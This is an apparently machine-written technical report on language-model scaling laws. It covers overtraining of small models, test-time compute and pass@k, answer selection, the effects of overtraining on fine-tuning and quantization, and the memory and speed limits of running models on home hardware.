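With k = 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. Both were fitted to shorter runs and tested on longer ones. The new formula's average error was 0.88 percent, against 1.98 for Chinchilla, on the 404-run grid, and 0.58 against 1.44 on a second grid of 134 runs. On runs both larger and longer than the fitted ones, the new formula was far better on the second grid (0.70 percent against 5.17) but hardly better on the first (2.31 against 2.46). No run in either grid used more than 512 billion tokens, so no model above a billion parameters got past roughly 500 tokens per parameter.

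### Why sizes and ratios have to vary separately

Some fits can't say anything about other ratios, however many runs they contain. Suppose every run uses the same ratio k, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. If α = 0.35 and k = 20, for example, the bracket equals 2 (in suitable units) both when A = 1 and B = 2.85 and when A = 1.5 and B = 1.43. The two pairs fit every run at 20 tokens per parameter equally well. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts a 40 percent drop in reducible loss and the second a 20 percent drop. Predicting the effect of overtraining requires knowing which pair is right, and more runs at 20 tokens per parameter cannot show that.

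Real exponents are close but not identical, which makes A and B a little easier to separate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proves that the *condition number*, a standard measure of how poorly the data separate A from B, grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples it.

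They also trained about 1,900 small models and compared two ways of choosing the runs used to fit the formula. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other paired each of ten model sizes with each of 12 amounts of text, so size and data varied independently. When both fits were tested on the same held-out runs, the fit from the second design predicted them better in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons.

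That percentage comes from models with only 5 to 77 million parameters, and the 1,500 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same training runs with different random starts for the fitting software. In a small preliminary experiment at ratios of 10 to 15, the varied design won 19 of 30, which could be chance. On ten public collections of other groups' runs, it won about half the time. The proof covers only runs at a single ratio, and the size of the advantage for designs with several ratios is still unknown at realistic scales.

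Kricheli and colleagues then applied a simple test of how widely the ratios are spread to 24 published studies. Thirteen failed, three of them because they used only one ratio. The runs of Hoffmann and colleagues and of Sardana and colleagues pass. Those of Gadre and colleagues pass narrowly, but fail if the test gives more weight to the runs that most influence the fit. A failure means the data hardly separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, though the predictions may still be right. A pass doesn't guarantee good constants, as the published Chinchilla fit shows.

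The DataDecide suite trained all its models at 100 tokens per parameter. A formula with separate terms for model size and data predicted the results of its 1B models with a relative error of 231 percent, while a simpler formula based on compute alone was off by 6.5 percent.

### Checking an extrapolated claim

Anyone who reads that a small model will match a larger one after so many trillion tokens can check a few things:

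- Did any fitted run have a similar ratio at a similar size? A 151M model at 10,000 tokens per parameter says little about an 8B model at 2,000.
- Did size and ratio vary independently? Kricheli and colleagues suggest at least two ratios far apart, such as 20 and 400, with the same spread of model sizes at each.
- How much more compute does the predicted run use than the largest fitted one? In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), predictions became reliable once the gap was below a factor of 100 to 300. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found the Chinchilla formula already poor at a factor of 50, so even the lower figure is no guarantee.
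- Does the answer survive another published set of constants, or a change in the last digit of an exponent? If it moves from 16 trillion tokens to "impossible", the formula hasn't settled the question.
- Do the constants give a sensible compute-optimal ratio at the sizes in question? Something near 20 is reassuring, and 2.4 is a warning.
- Is the prediction about loss or about a benchmark? Loss extrapolates better than an average of many tasks, and an average far better than any single one.

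## Letting a small model try many times

The scaling formula describes how well a finished model predicts text, but the same model can give better answers if its user runs more computation on each question. This is called *test-time compute*. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using it. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In parallel scaling, it produces several independent answers, and something then has to choose among them. Small models can gain a lot from test-time compute. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and 41.7 with it off.

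Because a small model uses less compute per token, it can afford more reasoning or more attempts than a large one.

### Several attempts on one budget

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To compare models of different sizes, give them the same inference budget. If C_inf is the compute allowed per token of answer, a model with N parameters can make

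k = C_inf/(2N)

attempts. With a budget of 160 billion FLOP per token, an 80B model gets one attempt and an 8B model gets ten. On a question that the 80B model answers correctly 60 percent of the time and the 8B model 20 percent, ten attempts give the small model an 89 percent chance of at least one right answer. On a harder question, where the rates are 30 percent and 1 percent, ten attempts bring the small model to only about 10 percent. To draw level, it would need a p of 8.8 percent on the first question and 3.5 percent on the second.

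Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, also found that the benefit depends on problem difficulty. At equal FLOP, test-time compute could let a small model outperform one 14 times its size, but only on problems where the small model already had some success.

Putting a benchmark's average p into the formula overestimates the share of questions that repeated attempts will solve. If a model has p = 0.4 on half the questions and p = 0 on the rest, its average is 0.2, and the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 89 percent of the questions, but they solve only about 50 percent. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this shortcut can only overestimate.

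### Scaling laws that include the attempts

Nicholas Roberts, Sungjun Cho and colleagues, in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, work out how to train a model that will make several attempts. Sardana and colleagues added training and inference compute into one total, but Roberts and colleagues set a separate limit on each, 6ND for training and 2Nk for each token of answer. Their first approach adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

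L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L measures performance on a task, as the average negative logarithm of pass@k, and the constants come from a fit to that task. More attempts shrink the new term. But since k = C_inf/(2N), doubling the model's size halves the attempts and makes the term larger. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero, as for the Chinchilla rule, gives

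αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

The last term is new, and it shifts the best choice in the same direction as heavy use does in the Sardana calculation.

The second approach models accuracy directly, using an S-shaped curve to convert the Chinchilla loss into an average accuracy. It then assumes that p varies across questions around that average according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Calculating pass@k from the whole distribution avoids the overestimate that comes from using the average alone.

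Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They took 85 of the models from an existing collection and trained the other 21 themselves, at higher ratios of tokens to parameters. The eight tasks were four established benchmarks and four sets of 1,000 simple questions written by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both versions recommended much smaller and more heavily trained models than the Chinchilla rule does, the second more so than the first.

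They then fitted the formulas to the 85 existing models alone and predicted the results of the new overtrained ones. Both predictions were somewhat too optimistic, with a relative error of 2.8 percent for the first approach and 8.4 percent for the second.

They also compared the best overtrained model with the best conventional one at the same training compute (2.56 × 10^19 FLOP) and the same inference budget (2 × 10^9 FLOP per token). The overtrained model won on all eight tasks. Three of the results are below, with the number of attempts calculated from the budget:

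| Task | Overtrained model | Attempts | pass@k | "Chinchilla-optimal" model | Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 37M | 27 | 49.9% | 455M | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning (generated questions) | 37M | 27 | 57.9% | 901M | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 149M | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.07% |

With this much training compute, the 37M model gets about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and the 455M model about 21. But the conventional model is a weak baseline on five of the eight tasks, because there it has 901 million parameters and gets only about five tokens per parameter.

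The advantage remained after fine-tuning on the three tasks that have training sets. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the best overtrained model reached 66.8 percent after fine-tuning on the answers alone, compared with 57.6 percent for the best conventional one. The recommended amount of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, which fits other evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

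### From 37 million parameters to 8 billion

These models are all much smaller than the ones people run on laptops. The largest has 901 million parameters, and Llama 3 8B took about 28,000 times as much training compute as the most compute-intensive run in the set. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecast to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of that run, although scaling formulas have proved reliable only when extrapolated by a factor of a few hundred at best. Their tests support the direction of the effect at small scale but provide little evidence about the right number of tokens per parameter for an 8B model.

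In a talk recorded in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts pointed to a real model near the forecast. Liquid AI trained its LFM2.5-350M on 28 trillion tokens, or about 80,000 per parameter. At least one developer has therefore made a similar choice, but a developer aiming at small devices would overtrain a 350M model even if users asked each question only once.

The pass@k figures are also calculated, because the models never made 27 attempts. Roberts and colleagues took the probability that each model gave to the exact text of the right answer and put it into the formula. This helps explain why the scores on ARC-Easy are below 1 percent, when guessing among its four options would get 25 percent. It also means that they never had to pick the right answer out of 27 attempts. In the talk, Roberts described the method as drawing several answers, checking them and choosing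 one that passes. The scaling law accounts for drawing the answers but assumes that checking them is perfect and takes no compute.

### Choosing among the answers

Without a checker, the obvious way to choose is to take the most common answer. With enough attempts, this will be whatever answer the model tends to give most often, even if it is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time, ten attempts will include the right answer 97 percent of the time, but the most common answer across a large enough number of attempts will almost always be wrong.

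Bay and Yearick analysed a public set of 256 attempts by Llama 3.2 1B at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27 percent of the time. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45 percent after about 64 attempts. The gap between producing a right answer and selecting it is usually narrower for stronger models. Across the three models in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), 16 responses included the right answer 87.7 percent of the time, and voting selected it 78.4 percent of the time. Voting isn't always the best way to choose an answer. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of difficult web searches, making 16 attempts instead of one raised the share of questions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash got right at least once from 9.3 to 38.3 percent. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident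 did better than voting but reached only 24.6 percent.

A checker can help choose among a small model's answers, but it has to be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, about the size that fits on home machines, with four attempts per question. Answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8 percent of the time, and answers with one vote 9.7 percent of the time. Those are odds of about 3.5 to 1 and 0.11 to 1, so a checker must be about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one to justify overturning a three-to-one vote. This ratio was only 1.6 when the small models checked their own answers to school mathematics problems, compared with 47.5 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

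The small models were 2 to 3 points less accurate when they checked their own answers than when they voted. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, they closed 71 to 93 percent of the gap between voting and pass@k, depending on the benchmark. That judge has 117 billion parameters, which take up about 58 GB at four bits each, so it won't fit on a gaming card even without the small model. Someone with a machine that can run it might do better to ask it the question directly, though Agrawal and colleagues did not test this. *T1* (2025), which tries to make small models better checkers, also notes that earlier successes with many attempts paired a small model with a large checker.

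The assumption that checking takes no effort is reasonable when a program can check the answers, as with software that has good tests or proofs that a proof assistant can verify. On those tasks, a small local model that makes many attempts can get close to its pass@k.

### Trading training compute for thinking time

Villalobos and Atkinson made the best-known early estimate of the trade-off between training and inference compute in 2023, and Epoch AI reproduces their table. They thought that where answers are easy to check, repeated attempts could save up to 3 orders of magnitude of training compute in exchange for 6 orders of magnitude more inference. Where answers are hard to check, the most they expected was ten times less training for 28 times more inference. Their rule of thumb was that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute and adds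 somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, have since provided better evidence. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match its reasoning counterpart. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other pairs of models and other mathematics and science benchmarks were around ten times, with wide uncertainty. A comparison of Claude models attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Thinking's share is probably larger, because even with extended thinking off, the newer Claude model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

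*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models trained with different amounts of compute. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 inference tokens, and the best trained with about 10^24 used 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although Ruiloba Portilla gives 1.4. Both figures are close to the 2023 estimate. Token counts may overstate the extra inference compute, because models trained with less compute are often smaller and use fewer FLOP per token.

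The exchange has limits, because in the same data scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are useful to compare because they came out on the same day and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget on every benchmark compared. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench.

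Reasoning therefore helps a small model catch up with older models that answer straight away. It helps much less in catching up with a current frontier model, which also reasons at length.

### What attempts cost on a personal machine

A chip in a data centre serves many users at once. At each step, it reads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them to generate every user's next token. The provider can also spread one user's attempts over several chips. A personal machine usually has a single user, who waits while it does all the work. Suppose a laptop generates 40 tokens a second and a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per answer. One answer takes about four minutes, and eight answers in a row take more than half an hour. A model that needs 14 times as many tokens to match a better-trained one would take nearly an hour per answer.

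Running a few attempts at once removes much of the wait, because the machine reads the parameters once for all of them, as a server does for its users. For models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, *SimpleTool* (2026) found that generating eight sequences at once took only about 8 percent longer per token than generating one. That would cut the half hour to about four and a half minutes. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) found little extra delay or energy use for up to about eight attempts on a small Nvidia processor. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) found that a 1.5B model making eight attempts on a phone used less energy than a 3B model making one, with similar accuracy in mathematics. Larger batches eventually run out of computing power, or of memory for the text that each attempt has written so far. Batching doesn't speed up a single long chain of reasoning, because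 each token depends on the one before.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would make open-weight models somewhat less important. Anyone can download the parameters, but they still need hardware to run them many times.

Batching also weakens Roberts and colleagues' case for choosing an even smaller model. Their formula gives a 4B model two attempts for each attempt by an 8B model, because it counts only FLOP. If the 8B model is right half the time, the 4B model needs to be right only 29 percent of the time to match it. But on a home machine, reading memory usually limits speed more than arithmetic does, so running a second attempt alongside the first adds little time for the 8B model. The maker of a local model therefore has little reason to make it smaller than memory requires just to allow more attempts.

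## How overtraining can hurt fine-tuning and compression

The scaling formulas describe a model at the end of its main training run. Before the model runs on a laptop, its developer fine-tunes it to follow instructions, and someone quantizes it to fit in memory. Both steps change its parameters. These changes can hurt a model more if it has trained for a very long time, cancelling part of the gain from the extra text.

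### Fine-tuning after a long run

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the open model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training. They used the same conversations for every copy and chose the best *learning rate* for each, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Before fine-tuning, copies trained on more text always scored higher. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by about 3 percent on a test of following instructions and 2 percent on school science questions. It scored about the same as the copy trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

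The harm therefore cancelled the gain from the last doubling of the training text, from 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that doubling lowers the loss by only 0.016 at any model size, so a little damage is enough to cancel the gain.

The result also depends on the task and the model. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same copies to answer questions about images, the copies with more training still did better at the new task, and the harm appeared only on some general tests. OLMo-7B showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained long enough for the harm to appear. Llama 3 8B, at 1,875 tokens per parameter, lies between the two.

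Springer and colleagues attribute the harm to parameters becoming more sensitive to change as training continues. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise did more damage to models that had trained on more text. With more training, the loss of the noisy models first fell and then rose, and the rise began earlier when the noise was larger. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best rate for each model helped only in some cases. Across six fine-tuning tasks, the 30M model eventually got worse at predicting ordinary web text on four and at the new task itself on two.

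They also prove that the effect can occur in a very simple two-layer network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². It also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by

(2dγ² − σ)σ

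This helps only while σ is greater than 2dγ². Later features are weaker, so long training eventually reaches features that make the noisy network worse. A similar result holds for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from the old one. Keeping the parameters close to their starting values delays the harm but leaves the network worse at the new task. The proof covers only linear networks, so it can't show when a real 8B model would reach that point.

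### The learning rate or the amount of text

Developers lower the learning rate as a run goes on, so the later saved copies of OLMo-1B had trained both on more text and at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the harm to the lower rates.

Their explanation relies on *sharpness*, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards as the parameters move. If fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance r in a direction with curvature κ, the loss on the original text rises by about ½κr². In simple forms of training with a constant learning rate η, sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there, because steps of that size become unstable where the loss is sharper. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore lets sharpness rise ten times as high.

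Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is a useful test because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens and fell only near the end. Rofin and colleagues found that its sharpness was flat during the constant phase and jumped when the rate fell. The amount of general ability it lost in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Sharpness followed the same pattern in Apertus 8B, an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same number as Llama 3 8B. Rofin and colleagues accept that this evidence is correlational, and most of their fine-tuning tests used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

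The amount of text probably still matters. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every controlled run, and the models trained on more text were still more fragile. One possible reason is that they lowered the rate gradually, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. Curvature is also only a partial explanation, since they found that large changes raised the loss well above the ½κr² estimate.

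A developer can reduce the harm during fine-tuning by using a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models with the same training loss on the new task, those fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability. Doubling the step size doubles the drift in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the improvement in loss. Rofin and colleagues did not measure performance on unseen examples of the new task, where Springer and colleagues found that a very low rate can hurt.

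Another remedy is to use sharpness-aware minimization in the main training run, as Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. At each step, the method moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original parameters. This favours parameters around which the loss is flatter, but roughly doubles the compute per step. In a 60M model trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code, loss on the original text rose by 0.1 with the method and 0.5 without it.

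They also tried the method on a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They used it only for a final 50 billion tokens, which adds only about 1 percent to the training compute. Before fine-tuning, the model scored slightly lower than the standard version (42.9 against 43.2 on a set of benchmarks), but it lost 31 percent less from fine-tuning on mathematics and 35 percent less from instruction tuning. It did no better after fine-tuning on a music dataset. In the small models, higher learning rates and a shorter final phase of lowering them also helped, but sometimes made the base model slightly worse.

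### Losses from quantization

The best-known early result on quantization comes from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, up to nearly 1,000 tokens per parameter. They then stored each model's parameters at lower precision and measured how much the loss rose. The rise fits

δ = C · (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) · e^(−P/γ)

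where P is the number of bits per parameter and the other symbols are fitted constants. With their values (γ_D = 0.51, γ_N = 0.34, γ = 0.59), doubling the training text raises the penalty by about 42 percent, and removing one bit multiplies it by about five.

This adds a term that grows with D to the Chinchilla formula. At some amount of text, the growth in the quantization penalty overtakes the fall in the data penalty, and further training makes the quantized model worse. Setting the two rates of change equal gives

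D_crit = [βB · N^γ_N · e^(P/γ) / (γ_D · C)]^(1/(γ_D + β))

Each additional bit raises this amount about fivefold. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the effect is negligible at 8 bits. In models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, it becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that. People commonly run local models at 4 bits, so the result looked like a serious limit on overtraining.

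Later work found that the learning rate also affects how much quantization damages a model. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantized saved copies from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the damage stayed roughly constant through most of the run and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They also trained a 160M model on about 10 to 100 billion tokens of text, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and the damage was about the same in every case. With a 70M model, the damage still grew with the amount of text, but more slowly than under the gradual schedule Kumar and colleagues used.

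The 2024 formula is therefore unreliable for predicting how much quantization will harm a particular modern model. Its fit mixes the effect of the training text with that of the learning-rate schedule, and the models used to fit it are tens of times smaller than an 8B model. The warning still applies to developers who choose a schedule only by the unquantized model's loss, because lowering the learning rate improves that loss but makes quantization more harmful.

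Averaging several saved copies of the parameters can reduce the damage from quantization. In a 160M model trained at a constant learning rate, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging gave worse results at full precision than lowering the rate did, but better results at 3 bits. During SmolLM3's post-training, additional training for reasoning made the damage much worse, and instruction tuning and preference training then reduced it. The released model, a weighted average of two saved copies, lost less than either copy alone. When Watts and colleagues quantized their OLMo-2-1B models to 4 bits, sharpness-aware training reduced the damage on benchmarks by 40 percent.

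### Training with rounded parameters

A developer who knows that people will run a model at 4 bits can use *quantization-aware training*. The model makes its predictions with rounded parameters during training, so the parameters adapt to the rounding. This doesn't save training compute, because the rest of the arithmetic stays at high precision.

Kumar and colleagues found that rounding during training acts like a reduction in model size. A model trained with P-bit parameters behaves as if it had

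N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ_w))

parameters, with γ_w about 2.7. At 4 bits this is roughly three quarters of N. Putting three quarters of 8 billion into the corrected Chinchilla formula raises the loss by about 0.02, which is close to what one doubling of the text gains at 1.5 trillion tokens. Four-bit storage also lets about four times as many parameters fit in the same memory, which more than makes up for the reduction.

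This loss doesn't grow with the amount of training text, which is the important difference for overtraining. Kumar and colleagues assumed no further damage when a model runs at the precision it trained at. If the user compresses it further, the penalty returns, but it is smaller than for a model trained entirely at high precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which studies training at very low precision, also treats lower precision as a smaller effective parameter count and leaves the rest of the scaling formula unchanged. Quantization-aware training therefore removes much of the reason to expect a limit on overtraining at 4 bits, but a forecaster has to know whether the developer used it.

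### Enlarging an overtrained model

Developers can also reuse a finished small model. When home machines gain memory, for example, it might seem cheaper to enlarge an existing 3B model than to train a 6B one from scratch. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested this with more than 450 training runs. They enlarged some models by copying layers or widening them and then continued training. Others they kept at the same size and trained further on code or mathematics. The loss after the second stage fits

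L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. A larger D₁ gives the second stage a better start, but it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each additional token in that stage helps less. Liew and Kato suggest that the exponent would reach zero at around 10^17 first-stage tokens, far beyond any real run. On that figure, raising D₁ from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens would cut the exponent by about 29 percent.

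A 0.5B model enlarged to 1B was better than a new 1B model when the second training stage was short, but the new model overtook it as training continued. The formula also predicts that with enough second-stage text, a lightly trained starting model would beat a heavily trained one. This did not happen in experiments with a 15M model and the 0.5B model, and in the smaller model the differences became too small to distinguish from random variation. The evidence covers starting models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, most of them trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than SmolLM3.

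Overtraining therefore does little to help a developer make the next, larger model. If memory on home machines doubles, the developer may have to pay for most of a new training run, so forecasters shouldn't assume that compute spent on the old model carries over.

### Checking a particular model

A developer can check for harm from fine-tuning by saving copies of the model before and after the learning rate falls, fine-tuning each with its own best learning rate, and testing them on both the new task and general benchmarks. If a later copy scores higher before fine-tuning but lower afterwards, the extra training no longer improves the fine-tuned model. The developer can also quantize the saved copies to the precision that users will run and test them again to see whether compression is the problem. Both tests take little compute compared with a training run of several trillion tokens, and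 they matter most for models of about a billion parameters, where the clearest harm has appeared.

Few developers publish copies of a model saved partway through training, so outsiders usually have only the released version. The best check is to compare the fine-tuned model's scores at 16 bits and at the precision a home machine will use. The 16-bit score can make the lag behind the frontier look shorter than it is for someone running the 4-bit version. A large gap between the two scores doesn't show that overtraining caused it, because the learning-rate schedule, the post-training and the quantization method also affect the scores.

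## Working out what a laptop or gaming card can run, and at what price

A home computer's memory capacity determines whether it can hold a 4-bit model. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read that memory, largely determines how quickly the model generates text. Buyers pay for both, and machines vary widely in each.

### Memory

Three things take up memory while a model runs:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + overhead

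The *KV cache* is the model's working memory for the conversation. For every token so far, each layer computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which later tokens need for attention. Storing them avoids computing them again for each new token, but the cache grows with every token of the prompt and the answer:

cache = 2 × layers × numbers per key × tokens × bytes per number

To decide which models count as local, Epoch AI assumes that a model needs 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB of overhead for the software that runs the card. (A GiB is about 1.07 GB.) A 24 GB card has 22.4 GiB, so subtracting the cache and overhead leaves 13.8 GiB, or 14.8 GB, which holds about 27 billion parameters. The same calculation for a 32 GB card gives 42 billion, which Epoch AI rounds down to 40 billion.

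Reasoning models need more memory because their outputs are longer. Epoch AI notes that current ones can average 20,000 tokens, which would raise its cache estimate to 15 GiB. That would leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on the 24 GB card and about 25 billion on the 32 GB card.

The cache estimate is probably too high for most recent models. It suits an older design in which every attention head, one of the parallel units that do the attention calculation, stores its own keys and values. In Llama 3, groups of heads share them. The 70B version has 80 layers and 1,024 numbers per key, so at one byte per number 8,000 tokens take about 1.2 GiB. Putting that cache into the same sum gives much higher ceilings:

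| Tokens in the conversation | Cache design | Cache size | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Epoch AI's assumption | 6.6 GiB | 27B | 42B |
| 20,000 | Epoch AI's assumption | 15 GiB | 11B | 25B |
| 8,000 | Shared, as in Llama 3 70B | 1.2 GiB | 38B | 53B |
| 20,000 | Shared, as in Llama 3 70B | 3.1 GiB | 34B | 49B |

Epoch AI's list of local models includes Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, when the largest gaming cards had 24 GB and Epoch AI's stated ceiling was 28 billion parameters. The model does fit with a shared cache. A card sold as 24 GB also actually holds 24 GiB, which raises the ceiling by about another 3 billion parameters. For a particular model, it is best to use the layer count and key size from its published configuration in the cache formula.

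Small laptops run out of memory much sooner. StorageReview tested a Lenovo ThinkPad whose graphics chip has 8 GB of its own memory. The laptop ran Mistral, a 7B-class model, at 40 tokens per second, but could not finish a test with the 13B version of Llama 2, which needed about 12 GB in the software used for the test.

In MacBooks and some small desktops, the main processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. This pool can be as large as 128 GB on a laptop, but the operating system and open programs need part of it.

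### Speed

In an ordinary, or *dense*, model, the chip has to read every parameter to produce each token. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

At 0.54 bytes per parameter, a 27B model takes up 14.6 GB. The RTX 4090 reads 1,008 GB per second by Nvidia's specification, so it can generate at most 69 tokens per second with this model. A MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 GB per second, which limits it to 37 tokens per second. A basic M4 laptop reads 120 GB per second, which limits it to 8.

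The formula also works in reverse. Someone who wants at least 20 tokens per second can divide the bandwidth by 20 × 0.54 to find the largest dense model that is fast enough. The next table compares that with the largest model that fits, using Epoch AI's assumptions for 8,000 tokens and the manufacturers' bandwidth figures:

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Largest model that fits | Largest dense model at 20 tokens per second |
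|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 | 27B | 93B |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 42B | 166B |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 | 220B | 51B |
| MacBook Pro, M4 | 32 GB | 120 | 42B | 11B |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop | 128 GB | 273 | 220B | 25B |

A gaming card runs out of memory long before it becomes too slow, whereas the machines with shared memory become too slow first. A dense 220B model would fit on the DGX Spark, but would generate little more than two tokens per second. Even at 20 tokens per second, a 20,000-token answer takes about 17 minutes.

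Real speeds are usually below the ceiling. The software may be inefficient, as Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found with a model that fits comfortably on the card. Long conversations also slow generation, because the chip has to read the KV cache as well as the parameters. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next*, a collection of measurements from home machines, lists a Mac Studio desktop that generated 187 tokens per second at the start of a conversation and 95 once the conversation reached 32,000 tokens.

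### Why mixture-of-experts models suit laptops

Memory has to hold all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters, but the chip reads only the active ones for each token, so only those count in the speed formula. According to Hugging Face, the chip reads about 1.45 GB per token for a 34.7B-parameter model with about 3B active, compared with 16.7 GB for a dense model of about the same size. On an M4 Max, that would raise the ceiling from 33 tokens per second to 377.

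In practice the gain is large, but speeds fall well short of the ceiling. RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* collects results for Qwen4 35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December 2026. The name means 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The best M4 Max result was 106 tokens per second with the parameters stored at 6 bits, about 44 percent of the ceiling. A basic M4 reached 44 tokens per second at 3 bits, also a little over 40 percent of its ceiling. With so little data to read, arithmetic and the software's other work take up more of the time. Half the ceiling is a reasonable first guess for models like this, though it may be slightly high.

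*Speculative decoding* can increase speed. A small helper predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, so reading the parameters once can produce more than one token. RigBase's best M4 Pro result was 74 tokens per second with the technique and 66 without it. For the M5 Pro, the results were 86 and 34, but the machines had different amounts of memory, so the technique may not account for the whole difference.

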